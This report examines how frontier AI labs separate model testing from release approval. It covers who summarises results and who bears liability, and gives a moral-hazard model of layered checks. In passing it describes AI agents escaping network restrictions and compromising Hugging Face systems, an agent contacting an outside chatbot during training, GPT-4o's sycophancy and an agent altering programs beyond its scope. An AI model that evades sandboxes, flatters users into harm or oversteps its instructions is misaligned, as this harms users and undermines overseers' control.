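# Separating AI model testing from release decisions, and whether handing over responsibility weakens the checks

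## Who tests a model, who approves its release, and who answers for harm

Companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test each new model before they release it. Testers look for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. They also look for misbehaviour, and for safeguards that a determined user could get around. At most of these companies, different people train and test the model, and often neither group has the final say on release. Outside testers, some of them government bodies, now do some of the testing. Companies divide the work this way partly to make the checks more objective, but it may also lead each person to check less because others are checking too.

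### From the end of training to release

The people who build and train a model are the developer team, and the versions they save during training are checkpoints. Outside testers may have to start on a checkpoint because the finished model arrives too close to the launch. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, reports that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had its first checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and preliminary results on 1 August, and that OpenAI released the model on 7 August. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, has considered doing most of its work on earlier "proxy" versions, but its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* left open how similar a proxy must be to the released model.

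The developer team now gives the checkpoint to the evaluators. This is one of several handovers, points at which results, or the duty to check, pass from one group to another. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Evaluators have considerable choice about how thoroughly to test, and *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the large developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes several methods. The cheapest compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the company has already judged safe, and takes days. If the scores are high enough to cause concern, evaluators can test whether the model removes a specific obstacle, for example by coaching a novice through laboratory protocols. That takes between a few days and a couple of weeks. The most realistic method simulates a large part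 of an attack. Novices attempt a core sequence of steps, some with the model's help and some without, and the evaluators compare how often they succeed. Developers may not be able to afford such a study for every model.

Evaluators may be employees or outsiders. A second check is a later inspection of the same work by another person or body, as when outsiders review what employees have already tested. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the company with access to its internal systems. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same commitment.

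After two or three weeks, the imagined company has thousands of logged conversations and many scores, too much for a chief executive to read. Somebody has to write a summary, and whoever writes it chooses which results come first and how much doubt to express. At OpenAI, a committee of the company's own safety leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence. Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It then assesses the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. More recently, the company has introduced safety cases, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). These are written arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a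 stated use.

The summary goes to the approver, the person or body that must consent to the release. The release decision covers whether to make the model available, inside the company or to the public, and on what conditions. Availability inside the company counts because employees can do real work and cause real damage with a model that no customer has seen. OpenAI treats internal and external use as separate stages and requires a safety review before a model advances. If the imagined company works the same way, it makes one release decision for staff use and another for customer use.

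Tests rarely produce a plain "safe" or "unsafe" result for the approver. Frontier Model Forum describes the typical approver as someone with the authority to stop a release, the standing to weigh competing priorities, and formal responsibility for accepting the remaining risk. In a template framework from METR (2025), the company compares its test results with risk tiers before it decides whether to proceed. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for AI developers promise to proceed only when they judge the risks acceptable. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they must also leave a safety margin for abilities that the tests failed to bring out.

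Outsiders can't always tell who approves a release. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. They also urged OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company a low mark on a similar point because its published process, "plan; evaluate and mitigate; and decide", didn't give enough detail on which bodies took part.

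Once the model is on sale, the first people to suffer from anything the tests missed are users, or third parties who may never have used it, such as a firm whose network an attacker breaks into with the model's help. Families have brought wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. The company bears a loss from such harm only if a court, a contract or public anger forces it to.

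### Task, authority and loss

A manager at the imagined company who says "the evaluators have signed off" could mean that the evaluators have finished testing, that they agreed to the release, or that they will share the blame if it goes badly. The phrase "handing over responsibility" conflates testing, approval and accountability, though a company can hand over any one of them and keep the other two.

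A developer can have others check its model. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the hacking abilities of its forthcoming model, Astra, before deploying it (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Others would do part of the testing, but OpenAI would still decide on deployment. Outside testers are wary of having their work mistaken for approval. The AI Security Institute considered the science too young for its evaluations to certify a system as safe, and offered them as an independent check on companies' claims.

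A company can pass on the authority to decide, for instance by promising not to release a model without an outside body's consent, but companies seldom do. At most laboratories, as Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but can't stop anything. A government can also take the authority without the company's agreement. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 worldwide. According to *Check Before Launch*, in which the think tank Third Way argues for mandatory vetting, the order wasn't based on a systematic evaluation. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had played no part in the earlier safety evaluations, and control over access passed to people who had not tested the model.

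The company can also pass on the loss. Suppose it licenses its model to a firm that makes software for hospitals, and that firm agrees to pay any claims from patients. The same evaluators test the model and the same executive approves it, but the software firm pays if patients are harmed. This is a liability transfer, an arrangement in which someone other than the first checker bears some or all of the loss if a fault gets through. The retained share is the part of the loss that the first checker still bears. If the software firm agrees to cover only 70% of any claim, the company's retained share is 30%.

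These arrangements can occur in any combination. A company could send all its testing to an outside laboratory and still pay every claim, or test in-house while a regulator holds a veto over release. They may also affect checking in different ways. Handing over testing reduces the first checker's work, while handing over liability for harm removes one reason to do that work well. When someone else takes over the release decision, the tester has less say over the result, and the new approver depends on what the tester chooses to report.

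### Two expectations about separation

The case for keeping testers and approvers separate from developers is that developers who have spent a year on a model want to see it released, and may have a launch date to meet and a bonus that depends on it. They can be entirely honest and still read an ambiguous result as a pass. An evaluator who reports to a different manager loses less by delivering bad news. The Frontier Model Forum also gives this reason for separating evaluators from final decision-makers, saying that it lets technical experts consider safety without direct pressure from the project. On this view, separation improves judgement, and a company with separate evaluators should find and act on faults that a team checking its own work would have explained away.

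Dividing these roles could also weaken the checks. The developer team may skip a tedious round of its own checks because it knows that evaluators will test the model later. The evaluators may rely on an outside laboratory to test the model after them and on the approver to make the final decision. The approver may then ask few questions because two sets of experts have already tested the model. Each has a sensible reason to rely on the others. Economists have modelled when a second check weakens the first, and the answer depends on details such as who pays for a missed fault. The industry's own guidance reflects part of this concern, since it recommends a clearly accountable decision-maker to avoid "diffuse responsibility across teams".

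Both expectations could be correct, since separation could make every check more honest but less thorough. The measure that matters would then be the escape probability, the chance that a fault exists and passes every check. Evidence that separate evaluators report more problems than builders do would support the first expectation but wouldn't test the second. Testing the second requires finding out whether the first checker becomes less careful when another check follows, or when someone else bears the loss.

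The EU Code seems intended to separate oversight from development without letting developers treat safety as someone else's job. Under the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company can meet its duty to define responsibilities by dividing them among four groups. A board committee oversees risk management. The executives who run research or product development own the risks that their work creates. Another executive, who must not run research or product development, monitors how they manage those risks and conducts risk assessments. An audit function then gives the board assurance about the whole system. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests that auditors might also check whether evaluations measure what they are meant to, and review the controls on releases and overrides. Each added layer gives the company another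 chance to catch a fault, but it also gives people someone else to rely on to catch it.

### Why effort is hard to see

Checking effort is the time, money and attention that people spend looking for faults before release. Separating testing from release decisions could raise or lower this effort, but it is usually impossible to measure directly. People see only the outcome, and a missed fault may reflect low effort, a hard problem or bad luck.

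Outcomes are weak evidence of how carefully a model was tested, as an example with invented figures illustrates. Suppose that one model in five has a serious fault, and that a careful evaluator finds 80% of such faults and a hasty one finds 50%. The chance that a model has a fault and the evaluator misses it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, with the careful evaluator and 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, with the hasty one. An observer who starts with even odds on which kind the company employs, and then learns that a fault got through, should put the chance of haste at 10/(10 + 4), or about 71%, which leaves a 29% chance that the evaluator was careful. Good outcomes are even weaker evidence. One release without an escaped fault raises the chance that the evaluator is careful from 50% to about 52%, and ten in a row raise it only to about 66%. The example also assumes that the observer learns of every fault that gets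 through, so it overstates how much can be inferred from outcomes. And if next year's faults are harder to find, so that a careful evaluator catches only half of them, a careful evaluator will have the same record as a hasty one has now.

AI testing has the added difficulty that a clean result may not mean the model is harmless. The model may lack the dangerous ability, or the evaluators may not have found the prompts, tools or extra training that would bring it out. The AI Security Institute admitted that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a motivated user could.

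Outside testers often publish how long they spent on a model, which is the most visible proxy for their effort. METR spent three weeks on GPT-5 and two on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had eight days with GPT-5.5, according to miclchen's compilation. These figures can't establish whether checking has become more cursory, because the organisations and their tests differ. The AI Security Institute also designs and reviews its tests, and even drafts its reports, before it receives a model, so a short testing period may follow months of preparation.

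Knowing the sequence of events doesn't settle the matter either. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's training runs and security tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. The chronology fits two explanations: nobody may have looked hard enough in May, or the traffic may have made sense only once the rest was known.

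Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that reviewers judge the decision rather than its outcome, by asking whether the people involved disclosed the evidence, stated their uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. They warn that judging by outcomes alone encourages people to act like a surgeon who refuses very sick patients to keep his death rate down. Evaluators can create a similar record by writing down their methods and scoring rules before they begin, as some developers do. But they often discover the flaws in a test only while running it, so a rigid plan can make the work worse. Even a well-kept record shows only which steps people took, not how much thought they gave them.

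## How test results reach the person who approves a release

OpenAI has published enough of its rules for an outsider to trace most of a test result's path from the evaluators to the chief executive. The central document is the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. It covers only severe harm in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

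In each area OpenAI defines two levels of ability: High, at which a model would make an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping someone with basic training to make a known biological weapon, and Critical, at which it would create an unprecedented danger. OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one. The procedure covers every major new model meant for the public, existing models that OpenAI changes significantly, and some agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that only staff will use. The Safety Advisory Group, the committee of OpenAI's safety leaders, rules on doubtful cases.

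### From test to decision at OpenAI

Evaluators begin with automated tests. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each test in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. The scores go into a Capabilities Report, along with any observations needed to interpret them, and the report goes to the Safety Advisory Group. The group considers the scores but isn't bound by them. It can conclude that the model has reached either level or that it hasn't, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by an outside organisation.

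If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways in which a malicious user, or the model acting on its own, could cause severe harm, and matches each to a safeguard. It also presents evidence of how well the safeguards work, assesses the remaining risk, and notes any important limits of the information. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose other conditions. OpenAI wants the group's requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

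The recommendation and the reasons for it go to "leadership", which means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the final decision and accepts the residual risk. It can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and also appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. The procedure includes no way to pass on a minority opinion, so the chief executive could receive a recommendation to release without learning that two members had opposed it.

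The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above leadership and can review decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course, so it can formally stop a release that the chief executive wants. In its 2024 *Update on safety and security practices*, OpenAI also gave the committee authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed, and said that the committee had examined the launch criteria and test results for the o1 model.

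The board can use that power only if it hears of a problem in time, and its access to the evidence has changed. The framework's first version, from December 2023, required the advisory group to send all reports to leadership and the board at the same time, according to the text in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on it. Under the 2025 version, the reports go to the advisory group, which sends its recommendations to leadership. The committee gets "visibility into processes", so a director who wants the underlying results may have to ask for them.

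The two versions also differ on who writes the reports. In 2023 OpenAI gave that job to its Preparedness team, which also ran the evaluations. In 2025 it specified what the reports must contain but didn't say who writes them. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the person who summarises the results also ran the tests, or whether that person works for a manager with a launch date to meet.

### The wording of 2026

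OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, added a written justification of why the company considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. For the decision procedure, the company refers readers to the 2025 framework, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach. Three months later, with its models approaching or crossing the old thresholds, OpenAI said it was rewriting the 2025 framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

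In November 2026 OpenAI described three stages in a model's life: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model must pass a safety review before each new stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the announcement, describes what happens between stages. Before employees can use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as its developers intend and how easily monitoring systems can detect misbehaviour. Some of these tests replay records of coding sessions inside the company. During internal use, the model can access the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. Before a public release OpenAI runs further tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and reviews the warnings its monitors raised during internal use. The person who approves the public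 release can therefore see how the model behaved in real work, information that wasn't available when employees first got it.

OpenAI's November wording on the advisory group is looser than its 2025 framework, under which every covered model's Capabilities Report goes to the group before deployment. In November, OpenAI said its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board committee. It required a safety review at each stage but did not say who conducts it.

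The word "may" could mean that the group's involvement in a release is now optional, so that managers closer to the project could approve one themselves. But it could also simply reflect the wider scope of the November text, which covers far more decisions than the 2025 framework did, including many about research experiments that a senior committee would have little reason to see. OpenAI also did not say that it had withdrawn the older procedure for releases. The difference matters because a company can't easily break a promise that something "may" happen, and legislators increasingly treat such documents as a way to hold companies to account, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out.

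Any OpenAI employee can propose that the company publish an account of a safety incident, and if staff disagree about publication, the advisory group decides, 日本時事新聞 reports. But the group can only advise on releases.

### Safety cases

An approver who receives only a list of test results has to work out whether they show that the model is safe to release. In a safety case, the authors must argue that it is. They state a claim, such as "malicious users cannot get help with a biological weapon from this model", and then give the evidence for it and the assumptions it depends on. For that claim, they might describe how they trained the model to refuse, how often expert attackers got past the refusals, and how quickly staff would notice an attacker who succeeded. A reader can then challenge a particular step. For instance, if the expert attackers had only two days, the claim about refusals is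 weak even if the other evidence is good.

OpenAI took up the idea in September 2026, but for training, which comes well before release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. The paper said this documentation would ideally amount to a full safety case, but called that an "aspirational north star" and conceded that AI developers would struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new and unexpected behaviour emerges as models become more capable. By November OpenAI was listing safety cases among the new processes that slow its releases, but it has not published a rule requiring one before a model goes on sale.

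### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI acknowledges that its two reports parallel those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The main difference is who decides. OpenAI's safety leaders advise the person who makes the decision, whereas under Anthropic's 2025 policy, since rewritten, the chief executive shared the decision with a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job was to see that the company followed the policy. If the two concluded that a model didn't need stronger safeguards, they had to send their decision and the Capability Report to the board before going ahead. They also had to send them to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors.

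Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2025 allows a model that reaches one of the company's defined danger levels to become generally available only after a governance body judges its safety case adequate. This looks like the strictest of the three rules, since a weak argument is enough to hold up the release. But several internal Google councils could fill the role, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that the councils' independence from the executives is unclear.

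| | OpenAI | Anthropic (2025 policy) | Google DeepMind (2025 framework) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Company evaluators, plus outsiders for some models | Company evaluators, plus outsiders for some models | Company evaluators, plus outsiders for some models |
| Who summarises | The Preparedness team in 2023; no named author since 2025 | Staff, in a Capability Report and a Safeguards Report | Staff, in a safety case for models that reach a danger level |
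| Who recommends | The Safety Advisory Group | No separate committee; internal and outside experts comment | No clearly identified body |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a designated person | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A company governance body |
| Who can block | The chief executive; the board can reverse the decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the trust receive some decisions in advance | The governance body, though its independence from the executives is unclear |

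All three companies leave the release decision to their own people. OpenAI has signed agreements with four organisations whose staff will assess its systems from inside the company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but those staff have no vote on a release.

### What can go missing on the way

Even if everyone follows the procedure, the approver may be deciding about a different model from the one evaluators tested. Some of the difference is deliberate. OpenAI measures dangerous abilities on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds, to learn what an attacker could extract after getting past the refusals. If that version can't help someone make a weapon, the public version probably can't either.

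An earlier checkpoint gives no such margin, because further training may add abilities that the evaluators never saw. A reassuring result can therefore be out of date by the time it reaches the approver. OpenAI tells its staff to reconsider a model's published safety report if later training materially changes what the model can do. But someone must first notice the change, and the surest way to do that is to repeat the tests. OpenAI also ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for a model derived from one below the High level, unless it has reason to expect a significant jump in ability. This saves a lot of repeated work, but it means OpenAI relies on the old model's results when judging the new one.

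Uncertainty is even easier to lose than an up-to-date checkpoint. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the indicative threshold on a test is 60 correct answers out of 100 and the model gets 55. With only 100 questions, chance could easily move the score ten points either way, so the evaluator writes that the true figure is probably between 45% and 65%. A colleague fitting a dozen such results on a page writes "below threshold", and the chief executive takes this to mean that the model isn't dangerous. Nobody has written anything false, but the chief executive hasn't been told that the model could be above the threshold.

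OpenAI has some protection against this. It treats the result of any one attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do, and it says in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. It did so with Astra in August 2026. Preliminary tests had not shown that the model was at the Critical level for cyberattacks, but Help Net Security reported that OpenAI paused any work on it that did not meet stricter security requirements. In that case the uncertainty reached the people making the decision and changed what the company did. Both of OpenAI's required reports have room for caveats, though the people who write them choose which are important enough to include.

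Testers also often lose time before a release. According to OpenAI's statement in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the company worked with more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries before it launched GPT-4o in 2024, and they had access to successive snapshots of the model for several months. OpenAI's system card, the safety document it publishes with a model, gives the dates as early March to late June. But OpenAI launched the text version on 13 May, so the testers had about ten weeks before the public could use it. The rest of the testing period fell between that launch and the later release of the model's voice features.

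METR's three weeks with GPT-5 and SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 were much shorter than the GPT-4o testing. METR had its preliminary results only six days before the GPT-5 launch, which left OpenAI little time to read them, ask questions and change its plans. The three figures don't form a clear trend, because METR and SecureBio assessed particular risks, while the GPT-4o testers covered a wide range of subjects, from languages to voices.

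Other evidence suggests that reviews have become shorter. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* cites reports that OpenAI had cut the time for safety reviews since GPT-4. It also includes a reply from Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, that automation had allowed it to strike "a good balance". The *Preparedness Framework* gives the same reasoning, that OpenAI releases models more often than it used to and so wants tests it can run quickly on each one. Automation can save weeks on a multiple-choice test about viruses, but it saves much less time in a study where novices carry out laboratory work, or for an outside tester who is still learning how a new model behaves.

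Companies seldom promise a minimum period between finishing tests and releasing a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of evaluations among the things these policies usually cover. A developer can meet a commitment to test before deployment by finishing on the morning of the launch, when a bad result would be very hard to act on.

Delay can also occur after a clear warning. On 20 September 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs found a gap in its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work didn't stop for another two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reports. Hours may matter in a training run. The equivalent delay for a release is the time between an evaluator's first doubt and when someone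 with authority hears of it.

### A proposal to keep three records

In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026), an independent researcher, offers a remedy for several of these losses. Organisations would keep the test result, the assessment of the evidence and the deployment decision in separate records, so that none could be substituted for another unnoticed. The test record contains the counts and the range of uncertainty. In the assessment, the evaluator labels each safety claim as supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. The decision record lists who authorised the deployment, the conditions and an expiry date.

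The value of keeping them apart is clearest when a test finds nothing. Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share p of its uses. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that the evaluator can't yet exclude with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 29 clean trials, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%. It takes 299 clean trials to bring that upper limit below 1%, and 2,995 to bring it below 0.1%. Two evaluators could therefore both report "no failures found" even if one had a hundred times as much evidence as the other. Under Srivastava's scheme, the organisation has to choose the highest rate it will tolerate before testing starts. If it chose 0.1% and ran 29 trials, the decision-maker sees the claim marked "unresolved" instead of a pass. If the claim concerns a serious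 or irreversible harm, the rules forbid full deployment until someone resolves it.

To account for model changes, Srivastava ties each piece of evidence to the exact configuration that produced it. Staff declare how heavily the evidence depends on each component. If it depends critically on the model, a major update invalidates the evidence, a minor one requires a new test, and a small patch requires a person to confirm that the result still holds. When evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supports returns to "unresolved" and the approver must review the authorisation again. An evaluator who tested a July checkpoint could not present the result as evidence about the August release. However, the scheme has no rule for a long series of small changes, which may be how successive checkpoints of a model differ. Srivastava leaves each organisation to set its own limit.

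Under Srivastava's rules, the person who approves a system that could do serious harm must not be responsible for the evaluation or for the business. A chief executive who answers for revenue as well as safety would probably not qualify, which would rule out OpenAI's present arrangement. Srivastava also forbids organisations to record a transfer of risk as a reduction in harm, since a model is just as dangerous after a customer agrees to pay for any damage.

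No one has shown that the scheme improves decisions. Srivastava demonstrates it on an invented customer-service agent that issues refunds, acknowledges that it has no empirical validation, and lists seven hypotheses for others to test. It would also be costly for the most realistic AI evaluations, because putting 2,995 novices through a laboratory study is impractical. And a company could fill in every record correctly even if its tests were poor. The scheme would, however, make it harder for an approver to claim later that the summary had looked fine.

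### Two decisions at OpenAI

On 25 April 2025, ten days after it published the new framework, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and in early May it published a post-mortem describing how the testers' concerns had reached the people deciding on the release, who approved it anyway.

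The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who talk to a new model at length before launch, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mainly worried about its tone and style, and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's researchers had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured it. The company had to weigh good test and trial results against concerns that nobody could quantify. It relied on the results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

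The testers' doubts did reach the people who decided, so a better summary would not have been enough. There was no accepted way to weigh a vague concern against a measured benefit. The measurements were also poorly suited to the question. People tend to like being flattered, so a user trial could make the fault look like an improvement, and adding more users would only have made the misleading result look more certain.

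The new framework would not have helped much either, because it covers catastrophic harm from weapons, cyberattacks and runaway AI research. A model that encourages a user's worst ideas falls outside these categories. Srivastava's labels might have done better, because "the model does not flatter users into harm" would have been an unresolved claim. But the label would have stopped the release only if someone had thought to write down the claim and classed the possible psychological harm as serious. OpenAI's remedy was to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the evidence is a matter of judgement and the user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing.

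In September 2026 OpenAI faced a similar choice and decided the other way. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. When asked to repair one program, an agent with that fault might also alter others that its user had never mentioned. In its November account, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding a model back when it needs more time to meet the company's safety standards.

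Here an internal result about behaviour was enough to stop a commercial launch, as OpenAI had promised after the GPT-4o episode. The procedure may have improved, but the circumstances had also changed. The evidence against GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have been more specific than a feeling that something was off, and an agent that exceeds its instructions can do more obvious damage than a chatbot that flatters. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face's systems only two months earlier, so another incident would have been very damaging to the company. Almost any procedure might have led to the same decision under that pressure.

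Outsiders also know much less about this decision than about the earlier one. OpenAI has not published an account of what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, whether anyone argued for release, or whether the board committee took part. The post-mortem on GPT-4o exists because the failure was public. A company that holds a model back has less reason to explain how it reached the decision. If it overrules a tester's doubts and nothing goes wrong, outsiders may never hear of it. OpenAI published a system card for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after the reports that it had shelved GPT-6.1. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a chapter on the model's internal deployment, the stage at which a tendency to exceed instructions could first have done damage.

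## When a second checker makes the first one check less

After OpenAI's developers check a model, the company's evaluators, sometimes an outside laboratory, and the Safety Advisory Group check it again before release. These later checks can catch faults the developers miss, but the developers know about them and may check less carefully as a result. Algebra shows when this drop in care lets through more faults than an extra check catches. The figures below are illustrative and don't describe any real company, so the comparisons between them matter more than their sizes.

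### A second check of fixed quality

Suppose a new AI model has a serious fault with probability p, and the fault causes a loss L if it reaches the public. The developer's team checks first and finds the fault with probability e, which represents the team's checking effort. The team repairs whatever it finds, at no further cost. Evaluators then catch a fraction q of the faults that remain. If a fault gets past both, the developer bears a share s of the loss, called its retained share.

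Looking harder costs more, and each extra point of e costs more than the last. A simple formula with this property is c·e²/2, where c measures how expensive checking is. The developer wants to keep the sum of its expected loss and its effort cost as low as possible:

s·p·(1 − e)·(1 − q)·L + c·e²/2

A small increase in e saves the developer s·p·(1 − q)·L for each unit of e and costs it c·e. It pays to keep looking until the two are equal, which gives

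e = s·p·(1 − q)·L / c

with e never above 1. The escape probability is p·(1 − e)·(1 − q).

In the first equation, q has the same effect as a cut in liability. A developer who expects evaluators to catch half of what it misses has the same incentive to look for problems as one who has no evaluators and pays half the loss. Both are cases of moral hazard, in which people take less care because someone else bears part of the loss from their carelessness and can't see how careful they were.

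Now let p = 0.2, L = 100 and c = 25. The table compares a developer working alone with one whose work goes to evaluators who catch half of the remaining faults.

| Developer's retained share | Developer alone: faults found | Developer alone: escape probability | With second check: faults found by developer | With second check: escape probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 4% | 40% | 6% |
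| 50% | 40% | 12% | 20% | 8% |
| 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 10% |

If the developer bears the whole loss, adding evaluators who catch half the faults that reach them makes escapes more likely. The developer halves its effort, so the share of faults it misses rises from 20% to 60%. The evaluators catch half of those, so 30% escape, compared with 20% when the developer worked alone. Evaluators would have to catch more than 75% of the faults that reach them to reduce escapes. On these numbers, escapes are most likely when evaluators catch 37.5%, because the developer cuts back its effort and the evaluators catch too few faults to compensate.

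In the other two rows the second check helps. In general, if the developer would find a fraction e₀ of faults when working alone, a second check lowers the escape probability only if q is greater than 2 − 1/e₀. At e₀ = 0.8 that threshold is 75%. If the developer would find half or fewer, the threshold is zero or negative, so any second check helps. Extra inspection therefore helps most at companies that were testing badly, and can let more faults through at a company that was testing well.

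The squared cost is used only for convenience. A better second check gives the developer less reason to look under any cost that rises at an increasing rate. If the developer's effort drops only slightly in response, the escape probability still falls. The equation also leaves out professional pride, which would keep most engineers looking even if their retained share were zero.

Total costs can fall when a developer checks less because evaluators also check. A developer working alone and bearing the full loss spends 8 on checking and expects to lose 4 (4% of 100), for a total of 12. With the evaluators, it spends 2 and expects to lose 6, for a total of 8. If the evaluators cost less than 4 to run, the arrangement saves money even though more faults get out. Similarly, people proofread a letter fewer times when a colleague will read it too.

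The saving depends on L including everyone's losses. Suppose each escaped fault also causes outsiders a loss U that the developer does not bear. The total cost is then 12 + 0.04U without evaluators and 8 + 0.06U with them. If U is more than 200, which is twice L, adding evaluators raises the total cost even if they work for free. U may be small for a faulty customer-service chatbot, but it could be many times L for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

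### How much of the loss a developer really keeps

A contract can lower s directly. If a hospital software firm covers 70% of patients' claims and there is no second check, the AI company that supplies its model would find 24% of faults instead of 80%, and the escape probability would rise from 4% to about 15%. Mortgage lenders went through a similar change when they began to sell the loans they had screened.

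The retained share can also be low without a contract. A victim may be unable to prove which AI model an attacker used, or that the attack would have failed without it. If victims can trace a quarter of the harm to the developer, and courts award exactly what each victim lost, the developer behaves as though s were 25%. Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Efficient Liability in Expert Markets*, study this problem for professionals such as doctors, who must decide how much effort to put into a diagnosis and whose mistakes are discovered only some of the time. They find that liability can get the expert to put in the right amount of effort, but that the best level of damages is sometimes well above the patient's loss.

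Bankruptcy limits liability because a company can't pay more than it owns. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars. Once a loss exceeds what the company can pay, s falls as the loss grows, so liability gives the weakest incentive to look for the worst faults.

### When the evaluators also choose their effort

So far the evaluators have caught a fixed share of faults, like a machine. Real evaluators also decide how hard to look. Let them find a fraction f of what the developer misses, at a cost of c·f²/2, with neither side able to see the other's effort. If each side had to pay the full loss when a fault escaped, the two would settle where

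e = p·(1 − f)·L / c and f = p·(1 − e)·L / c

With the same numbers as before, each checker finds 44% of the faults it could find, and about 6.2% of models are released with a fault. This gives the two checkers their lowest combined total of losses and effort, about 11.1. More faults still get through than when one developer works alone and bears the whole loss, but sharing the work reduces total effort from 8 to 4.9.

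Making each side pay the full loss means collecting 200 for a loss of 100. If they split the loss equally instead, each finds only 29%, and the escape probability rises to about 10.2%. The company then has more escapes with two teams than with the developer alone, and its total cost is slightly higher, at about 12.2 instead of 12.

Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that the problem with splitting the bill is general. He considered a group whose members share what they produce together but can't observe one another's effort. In the version in Border's (2004) lecture notes on the paper, also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, no rule that divides the whole output among the members can lead all of them to work as hard as would be best for the group.

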